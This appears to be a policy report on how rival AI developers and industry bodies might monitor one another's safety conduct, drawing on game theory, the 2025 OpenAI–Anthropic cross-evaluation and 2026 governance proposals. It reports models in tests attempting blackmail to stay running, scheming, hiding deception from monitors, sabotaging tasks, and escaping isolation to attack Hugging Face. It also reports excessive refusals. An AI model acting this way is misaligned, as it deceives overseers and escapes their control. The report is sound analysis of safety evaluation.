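Two other features of village lending are missing in AI. Stiglitz assumed that neighbours learn about each other's projects with almost no effort because they live near each other, whereas AI developers cannot easily observe one another. Joint liability also requires a cosigner who is still solvent when payment is due. It might encourage developers to prevent moderate harms, but after a catastrophe there may be nobody able to pay.

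### Repeated play, false alarms and silence

Companies that expect to deal with one another for years can punish a breach without any outside authority. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each choose how fast to develop. In one equilibrium, each firm keeps to the safe speed as long as everything it has seen of the other is consistent with restraint, and punishes any breach by racing forever.

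At moderate risk, this threat can sustain restraint only if the delay before a rival's progress becomes visible is below a certain limit. At low risk the firms race however short the delay, and at high enough risk they can sustain restraint however long it is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay.

In the model, firms see each other's progress late but always accurately. Real monitors make mistakes, which makes an agreement very fragile if it is enforced by a threat to race for ever after any breach. Suppose a monthly check wrongly reports a breach 2 per cent of the time. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70 per cent, so the agreement would probably collapse even if both firms had kept it.

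One remedy is to act only when two independent checks both find a breach, which would cut that chance to about 2 per cent. But if each check catches a real breach half the time, both will catch it only a quarter of the time. With a fine of 40, a developer would then expect to lose 10 by cheating, the same amount it gains, even if it faced both checks every time. Milder penalties for a first offence, like Castellón's small fines, reduce the harm from a mistaken penalty, but they are harder to defend where a single breach could be catastrophic.

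False accusations also weaken deterrence directly, because they penalise companies that have behaved well. If an inspection wrongly condemns an innocent developer with probability *f*, the inspection rate needed to deter breaches becomes *g* / ((*d* − *f*)*F*). In the original example, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 raises the required inspection rate from 0.5 to 0.625. A rival may knowingly make a false accusation if the accusation alone would drive away a competitor's customers. Somebody other than the accuser would need to check the evidence before anyone acts on it.

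The opposite danger is that a monitor finds a breach and doesn't report it. In the example, exposure costs the developer 40 and is worth 10 to the monitor, so both would be better off if the developer paid the monitor any amount between those figures to stay silent. Two developers that inspect each other could also trade leniency instead of money. A fine of 80 would make the monitor's silence worth even more to the developer. Raising the monitor's reward to match the fine would leave no deal that benefits both, but someone would have to fund the reward.

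Adding more monitors does not necessarily help. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considered a chain of guardians who each watch the next, have no ethical motives and can make private deals with their neighbours. He concluded that monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. Real inspectors often have ethical motives and reputations to protect, so the result mainly shows how much monitoring depends on such motives. Threats can keep a monitor from reporting, just as bribes can. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, modelled a monitor whom the monitored party can threaten with retaliation. A small AI company that buys computing power from a larger rival might hesitate to report that rival.

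Even fast and accurate news about a rival can do harm when firms distrust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop development permanently but learn of the other's stop only after a random delay. Each suspects that the other will never stop, whatever happens. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster.

In the worked example, a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster strikes. In one case, each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop at all. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units on average to arrive, two willing firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, they race to disaster in every equilibrium, because quicker news makes it less risky to keep going until the other firm has demonstrably stopped, and so each waits for the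 other. Below about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon see it and follow. The exact figures depend on made-up payoffs, but the temptation to wait for proof is realistic. This suggests that where trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could make matters worse, although a large one would help.

### Testing the monitor in secret

An inspector whom the developers hire jointly needs a reason to do the work. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a way to provide one. In his example, a restaurant owner, Ann, employs Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus only for reporting a mismatch, or only for reporting a match, he can make that report without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

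Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. He can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

Rahman turned this into a contract for a monitor, Robinson, and a worker, Friday. The owner usually asks Friday to work but occasionally asks him, in secret, to be idle. Robinson is paid if his report matches Friday's instruction. Suppose the owner asks for work 90 per cent of the time, and monitoring takes effort that Robinson counts as a loss of 1. He receives about 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting idleness. If he monitors, he earns 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting the effort. If he always reports work without monitoring, he also earns 1 on average. A slightly higher payment for each correct report would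 make monitoring the better choice.

A body that oversees an AI agreement could check its inspectors in the same way, by secretly asking a developer to leave a required safety test out of its records and seeing whether the inspector notices. Airport security agencies already test their staff similarly, by adding images of bombs to X-ray pictures of luggage. The planted act need not be dangerous or break any rule. Rahman remarked that the owner could ask Friday to change the colour of his socks instead, and so avoid losing his work. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a harmless marker in a training log, though finding it would show only that the inspector had read the log, not that he would recognise a dangerous training run.

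Rarer tests require a larger reward for passing each one. If the owner asked for idleness only 1 per cent of the time, Robinson's payment for spotting it would rise from 10 to 100. The scheme also fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do. Rahman acknowledged that nothing can stop Robinson from buying this information when there is only one worker, though adding a second would make it possible to design payments that prevent such collusion. Whoever gives the secret instructions must be independent of both the inspector and the developers, and must also be trustworthy, so the problem of checking monitors recurs at a higher level.

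### When it is dangerous to know a rival's strength

In all these models, better information about rivals helps enforce restraint. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that such information can also make a race more dangerous. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

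A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, its payoff is 1 minus the "enmity" between them. With an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and with an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins.

The danger depends on what the teams know about capabilities before they choose their level of safety. These are the probabilities of disaster for two teams:

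| What each team knows | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the more capable team wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Any more caution would let the other team overtake it by taking a bigger risk. Two teams that know they are almost level therefore take almost no precautions. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

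Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, but public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the last column of the table. In that case, a team can gain more by cutting corners than from any difference in skill, so a team that knows only its own strength gives up most of its safety in case the other is close behind. A team that can see it is well ahead can keep more of its safety. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy might damage trust and make agreements harder to reach, which their model does not include.

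The teams in the model also cannot make agreements or punish one another, and each chooses its level of safety once. As Fudenberg and Koh note, the model therefore leaves out the questions of observation and coordination over time that arise when firms can respond to each other. The results in the table are about what happens when competitors learn who is ahead, so they do not show that learning whether a competitor is keeping its promises is dangerous.

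Later research has extended the model in other ways. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a commitment by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. In this model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifted spending from safety to speed and made a disaster more likely once a firm succeeded. More rivals would therefore make the race riskier, as well as weakening each one's reason to monitor the others.

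In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, which let them move faster. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. So a report that a rival has cut corners may lead other developers to do the same, while a report that it has been careful may reassure them. The managers of a large company might respond differently from participants in a simplified game.

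Monitors of AI developers therefore need to separate information about capability from information about safety conduct. Capability is how advanced a company's models are and how fast they are improving. Safety conduct is what the company does to control them, such as running the tests it promised, restricting what its internal agents may do and reporting incidents. Rivals need to know about each other's conduct to trust an agreement on precautions, but they don't necessarily need each other's test scores. An inspector could examine both companies in detail and tell each only whether the other had kept the agreement.

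This separation is hardest to maintain when developers agree to slow down, which might be when it matters most, because the conduct the monitor has to check is how fast their models are improving. The monitor could still report only that every developer is below an agreed limit, not how far below. Developers would then learn less about who was ahead, but they would also get less warning that one of them was about to cross the limit.

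## What can developers learn by testing one another's models?

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on 27 August. Both companies now have much stronger models, so the scores are out of date, but the exercise is still the best evidence of what rivals can find out about each other.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models that powered ChatGPT at the time: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. Both Claude models are reasoning models, as are o3 and o4-mini, which means they can work through a problem in writing before they answer.

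OpenAI's researchers tested Claude through Anthropic's public API, which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside its models because they would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI could read at least some of Claude's written reasoning, so it had a little more than black-box access.

### OpenAI's tests of Claude

| What OpenAI tested | Method | How Claude did |
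|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Put a password in the model's hidden instructions, then try to extract it | Perfect scores, level with o3 |
| Putting the operator's instructions before the user's | Replay conversations in which users press the model to break its instructions | Slightly better than o3 |
| Refusing harmful requests | Ask 60 forbidden questions, with about 20 disguises for each | Slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
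| Tutoring without giving away the answer | Invent reasons why the tutor should solve the problem | Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better than Opus 4 with it |
| Getting facts right without web access | Ask about people and other factual subjects | Few false answers, but refusal rates as high as 70% |
| Scheming | Run 13 scenarios that reward deception, 100 times each | Almost no difference between the companies |

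The test of harmful requests also exposed errors in OpenAI's grading software. After reading a large selection of the failures themselves, the researchers concluded that these errors had caused most of Claude's apparent shortfall. In one case, a landlord wanted help hiding his prejudice against certain tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 told him to judge everyone by the same lawful criteria, such as credit history, but the software marked this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common with Claude, perhaps because OpenAI had developed its grading around the way its own models refuse.

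The researchers also found that Claude would sometimes answer a harmful question if the user put it in the past tense. Both Claude models, for example, described tactics that had once been effective for promoting racism, although their answers read much like a history lesson. The same trick led OpenAI's o4-mini to explain how a restaurant could forge its records before a health inspection.

OpenAI had designed the scheming scenarios with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In one, an agent can get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and the researchers see whether it breaks the promise. Each model schemed in fewer than 25 per cent of runs on average, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* A model with an average this low could still scheme consistently in some scenarios. One that schemed every time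 in three scenarios and never in the other ten would score 23 per cent. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model never or only rarely schemed.

The models' written reasoning was in some ways more informative than the scores. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote so plainly. Opus 4 often avoided mentioning deception while deceiving, which would make it harder to monitor. Some models also wrote that they suspected a test, so their behaviour may not have been typical.

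### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied more on AI agents for its testing. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* describes thousands of simulated conversations between Claude-based agents and the models. An investigator agent also carried out 50 open-ended audits of each model, each lasting about 100 turns. In other tests, researchers wrote fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a patient medical care.

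GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Often a direct request was enough. All the models would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. All of them were sometimes sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, and some, most often GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4, went along with users' delusions.

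On most measures, o3 did better than Opus 4, but it refused reasonable requests more often than any other model, in about 4 per cent of extreme cases, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4. The Claude models were the most successful at secretly sabotaging a task, mainly because they were better at long tasks in general. Anthropic's researchers found no extreme misalignment and were "not acutely concerned" that any of the models would carry out high-stakes sabotage or escape human control. The researchers were somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3.

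### How fair were the comparisons?

Each company knew its own models best, and this affected the results in ways that neither could fully correct. OpenAI's testers developed many of their manipulative conversations by attacking particular OpenAI models, then replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude may have had other weaknesses that these conversations did not test. The tutoring test disadvantaged OpenAI's models by leaving out the "developer message", an extra set of instructions that Claude lacked. With that message included, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75.

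Anthropic had similar difficulties. It ran most of its tests through text-based software that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have made o3 and o4-mini look worse than they were. Some of its tests required writing the first words of a model's reply, which OpenAI's API does not let outsiders do. Anthropic also used Claude to summarise and score much of the output, and Claude may have favoured models that resembled it. OpenAI warned against "sweeping claims" based on its results, and Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios were unlikely to match real use closely.

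OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests partly because they covered subjects it had not prioritised, such as whether models report wrongdoing by the organisations they work for. On other subjects, OpenAI said, the tests mostly found problems it was already working on. This is mildly reassuring about how well OpenAI knows its own models, but a company has an incentive to say so whether or not it is true. OpenAI also concluded that common testing software would make future exchanges easier, and suggested that government institutes and other independent evaluators could help provide it.

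### What the tests could not reach

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests but before either company had published its results, and Anthropic had not tested it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* reports that both companies said their newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, improved on the ones in the exercise. The companies' tests of each other's earlier models could not confirm this.

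Testing through an API also left out most of what a rival would need to know to trust an agreement. Neither company saw which behaviour the other rewarded in training or what the other's models did when used internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two AI researchers, have said that companies often failed to deploy safeguards on internal use. A rival with a customer's access cannot tell whether such safeguards are in place. The exercise also did not cover whether either company had kept its safety commitments. Because some external safeguards were relaxed, it could not show how well each company's complete product protected the public.

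The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that a newly released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an unreleased model both took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic had tested Sol, it might have noticed a tendency to cheat, but it could not have found the weakness in OpenAI's isolated environment that let both models escape.

### Access that a rival can withdraw

At the end of July 2025, at about the time of the exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access over another use of Claude, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the run-up to GPT-5, in "direct violation of our terms of service". The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* notes that those terms forbid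 customers to reverse-engineer Claude or use it to develop competing products.

American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models at coding, writing and safety. OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard". If OpenAI learns how Claude responds to dangerous requests, it can use the results to check on Anthropic or to improve a competing product, and Anthropic cannot tell which it is doing.

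Anthropic cut off one OpenAI team's access to Claude but said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A different OpenAI team had tested Claude, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder, said the cut-off was unrelated to the testing, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. OpenAI still published its findings about four weeks after the cut-off.

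There is therefore no good reason to think that Anthropic was punishing OpenAI for its safety research. But Anthropic wrote the terms, decided that OpenAI had broken them and imposed the penalty, and it could have done the same to the safety team. Unlike a farmer in Valencia, who could look at a neighbour's gate without permission, a developer needs a rival's permission to test its models through an API, and so has some reason to avoid giving offence during the tests. The companies could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a fixed period of access for safety tests and on a third party to settle disputes about it.

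### The agreement of 2026 that came to nothing

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal arrangement in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the idea predates that year's series of security incidents. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the story, describes a proposed legally binding agreement that would have covered only models already on sale. Under it, each company would have used an API to test the other's models for weaknesses and possible dangers, and promised not to keep the other's data.

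Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. Ehsan argues that the collapse reveals a trap "that no voluntary safety agreement can escape". That goes too far, since the companies completed the voluntary 2025 exercise. But it is discouraging that a deal offering such limited access failed.

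In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The leading companies had also signed a joint letter on the pace of AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither step is a mutual evaluation. As of early December 2026, no developers appear to have published a second mutual evaluation, and no Chinese company appears to have taken part in one.

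Developers can test one another's released models without a special agreement, as long as the terms of use allow it. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme worked with the company Thinking Machines Lab to write more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between competing principles. They tried these on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found contradictions and ambiguities in a published specification of how models should behave. Anthropic has also released Petri, a free auditing tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. If a company publishes a model's weights, as several Chinese developers do, a rival can run the tests on its own computers, where no one can revoke its access.

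### Why rivals read more than they share

A thorough safety test looks much like an attempt to copy the model. The tester sends thousands of requests and records the replies, and a company could use the same records for distillation, training its own model on another model's output. In September 2026, the US government accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, The Information reported. The accusation probably makes American developers even less willing to relax their safeguards for a Chinese tester. The promise in the draft agreement not to keep data would have reduced the risk of copying, but it might also have prevented anyone from checking the tester's conclusions afterwards.

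Unreleased models and training methods are more sensitive still. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and the product, so a company that explains it to a rival gives away an advantage. While OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, each company's executives pressed financial advisers for insight into the other's plans, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. Some banks that worked for both companies put up internal barriers between the two teams. Safety testers with access to a rival's secrets would need similar barriers between themselves and their colleagues.

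Handing over an unreleased model may also be dangerous. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners, presumably including any rival developer, must meet before they run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

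Developers therefore learn about one another mainly from what they publish. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation at OpenAI, often talks to researchers who study other companies' papers, risk reports and system cards (documents that accompany new models and describe their tests and risks). These researchers want to know how others monitor their models and train them to behave well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that sharing details privately with competitors is very hard, socially and legally, as people found when they tried a private programme for it. She adds that the public documents rarely contain enough detail to be as useful as they could be, which is one reason she wants companies to publish more evidence.

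The reports that developers publish on their own models can cover things that no API test would reveal. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. OpenAI's researchers could study the argument and both reviews, but they could not question the authors or choose what the report covered. Anthropic has promised to publish more regularly on how its models behave, using clear criteria, but it will write those criteria itself.

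### Would rivals tell the truth about each other?

Rival developers almost certainly have the skill to find faults in one another's models. In the 2025 exercise, each company found serious problems in the other's models within a few weeks, using little more than a customer's access.

It is harder to judge how honest Anthropic and OpenAI were. Neither seems to have exaggerated much. Anthropic reported that o3 had done better than its own Opus 4 on most measures, and OpenAI blamed its own software for failures that it could have blamed on Claude. But a company can favour itself without saying anything false. On one set of factual questions, Claude refused to answer much more often than o3 and made fewer mistakes, while the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for both. OpenAI gave Claude credit for recognising its uncertainty but stressed that so many refusals made it less useful,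 whereas Anthropic could have presented the same numbers as evidence in favour of caution.

The worst exaggeration came from someone else's widely shared post in March 2026, which announced in capital letters that "the AI you use every day" had helped plan terrorist attacks and attempted blackmail, as IBTimes UK reported. The models had done these things in simulations with some safeguards relaxed, and both companies had since released newer models. A company deciding whether to let a rival test its models has to expect this kind of publicity, even if the rival is scrupulous.

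Leniency would be harder to spot. Each company knew the other was about to publish findings about its models, which gave both a reason to be gentle. Anthropic's findings about biological weapons and terrorism suggest it was not very gentle. Still, readers of the two reports cannot know what either company chose not to test or left out of its report.

Publishing the tests helps with both problems. Anthropic released materials from its side of the exercise, so other researchers could run the same tests, challenge an inflated result or look for faults that Anthropic had passed over. They can do this only while they have access to the model. If rivals ever test each other's unreleased models, outsiders won't be able to repeat the work and will have to trust two companies that may each benefit from the other's silence.

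## What can industry bodies see, and what can they enforce?

If two rivals test each other's unreleased models, outsiders have to trust them to report the results accurately. An industry body could do the checking instead, with staff who work for neither company. Splitting the cost among all members would also ease the second-order dilemma. The AI industry already has a joint safety organisation, but it does not inspect its members. Three leading developers are planning a second organisation, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors.

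### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 and said an executive board would lead it. Amazon and Meta joined later. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed these six companies as its members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee and called it "an industry-supported non-profit". If the Forum investigated a member, it would be investigating one of its own backers.

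The Frontier Model Forum lists three tasks on its website: identifying good practice and supporting standards, advancing research, and helping companies, governments and others share information. None of these involves inspecting or penalising members.

The third task has produced the most relevant result, an agreement signed by all the members in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists these as flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards); threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously. Sharing is voluntary, stays within the member firms and covers only major risks to national security and public safety.

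These categories cover models and attackers but not a company's own conduct. A member can warn the others about a new jailbreak without revealing whether it ran the safety tests it had promised or what its models do inside the company. To enforce an agreement on precautions, rivals would need information about each other's conduct, but not necessarily about each other's capabilities.

The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement do not mention inspections, published findings about a member or expulsion. The full text is not public, as a participant pointed out in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how members enforce it. The same participant hoped that the Forum could help companies exchange safety research they would not want to publish. Cotra describes an earlier private programme that ran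 into social and legal difficulties, which suggests that this would be hard.

By February 2026, members had used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had earlier arranged for researchers at other companies to be notified of jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and of OpenAI's misuse reports. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The update does not give the number of warnings or name the senders, so one member may be contributing far more than another.

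A business commentary, *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to combat distillation by Chinese companies. They shared detection methods and information about customers who broke their terms of service. The three companies were monitoring outsiders who threatened all of them, so none had to expose its own failings or accuse another member.

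The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows another limit. Hugging Face is not a member, so it was not entitled to the Forum's warnings. Membership might not have helped much, because OpenAI took until 20 July to realise that its models were responsible. But a duty to report incidents could have prompted OpenAI to investigate the strange activity its staff had noticed in May.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes a duty to report incidents from its own work. It describes incident reporting as a one-way flow from companies to an authority, within a set time after something goes wrong. Information sharing with a government, by contrast, can be informal, and the Forum says that mutual agreement about what is useful can shape it. A company is unlikely to volunteer evidence of its own negligence on those terms.

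### A standards authority without a government

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had begun talking before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called that month for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

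The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight and tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

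The authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, according to Stan. 信報財經新聞's September report from Hong Kong, *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, adds that the standards would be voluntary and that the authority would decide which models count as frontier models. The companies had not decided who could join, how the authority would divide work with existing regulators, or whether it would test models itself.

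The last of these questions most affects what the authority could see. If it only certified auditors, it would depend on them for evidence, whereas testing models itself would let it compare companies directly and notice when an auditor had missed something. But tests just before release would come too late to catch dangerous internal deployment, and they would not show what a company had rewarded in training. The authority would therefore also need access during training and before internal deployment.

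Nobody has set out the new authority's enforcement powers. A voluntary body could withdraw a company's certificate, publish the reason or expel the company. The effect would depend on whether customers, insurers or governments cared. Expulsion from FINRA is a much stronger threat because US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, whereas an AI company that left the new authority could go on selling its models.

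In the inspection game, even constant inspection does not deter a breach when the penalty is too small. So if a developer would lose little by leaving the authority, hiring more inspectors would not deter breaches unless the inspectors were also better at finding them.

The founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. As of early December, they do not appear to have done so.

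### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short document on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

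News reports used two names for it. Mascellino calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump had ordered federal agencies to use for AI that day. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* both give its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The names appear to refer to the same document, since the signatories, the occasion and the four main promises are the same.

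Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
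3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord is broader than the Forum's agreement in that it concerns how a company behaves. An auditor who properly assessed controls during training would have to see things that no customer can. The fourth layer could also be valuable, because executives would find it harder to dismiss safety warnings from inside the company if the people giving them also reported to the board. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

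But the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers provides for a report to the other signatories or the public. A company would therefore learn little about whether its rivals were keeping their promises, unlike the farmers in Valencia, who jointly employed their ditch-riders. A board committee is also not always well placed to resist the chief executive. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can decide who sits on the board.

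The document also names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) observes. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, soon described a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. An auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) wanted rules that would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both work for auditing firms that could gain from such rules, since stricter qualifications would exclude some competitors. Their concern is still valid, because a company that can choose any auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one.

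The accord provides no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against one that falsely claimed to have passed an audit. That remedy would be indirect, and it would depend on the government's willingness to pursue a company it had told to police itself.

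The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and that the administration was considering binding rules. In early December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). These deadlines at least make it easier to see whether the companies have done what they promised.

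### How competition law gets in the way

AI companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, with little or no inquiry into the reasons. European Union law has a similar ban, but exempts agreements that bring benefits consumers share, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place.

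Sharing a jailbreak carries little risk under these rules because it does not tell rivals what a company plans to sell or charge. Exchanging release dates or details of unreleased products is much riskier, since companies could use them to avoid competing. This risk is one reason the Forum keeps its categories narrow. In its February update, the Forum mentioned "ensuring antitrust compliance" as a purpose of its legal and technical arrangements.

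An agreement to stop training new models for three months would be harder to defend because it looks like an agreement to limit output. The companies would say they were protecting the public, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. A society of professional engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A narrower agreement, such as one to run certain tests before release, would be easier to defend.

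Courts have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a shared problem, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could misuse a safety agreement in the same way, by agreeing that none of them would adopt an expensive precaution before the others.

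The president's signature would not exempt an agreement from competition law. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for fixing prices, even though they argued that officials had known and approved. The White House accord probably avoids this danger because each company promises to control its own models, and none promises to build or sell less. A company can also slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but it risks losing customers to rivals that keep going.

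The Forum has asked for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information, and several existing arrangements could serve as models:

- **A letter from the Justice Department.** Companies can describe a plan and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. This is relatively simple, but a favourable answer does not prevent private lawsuits.
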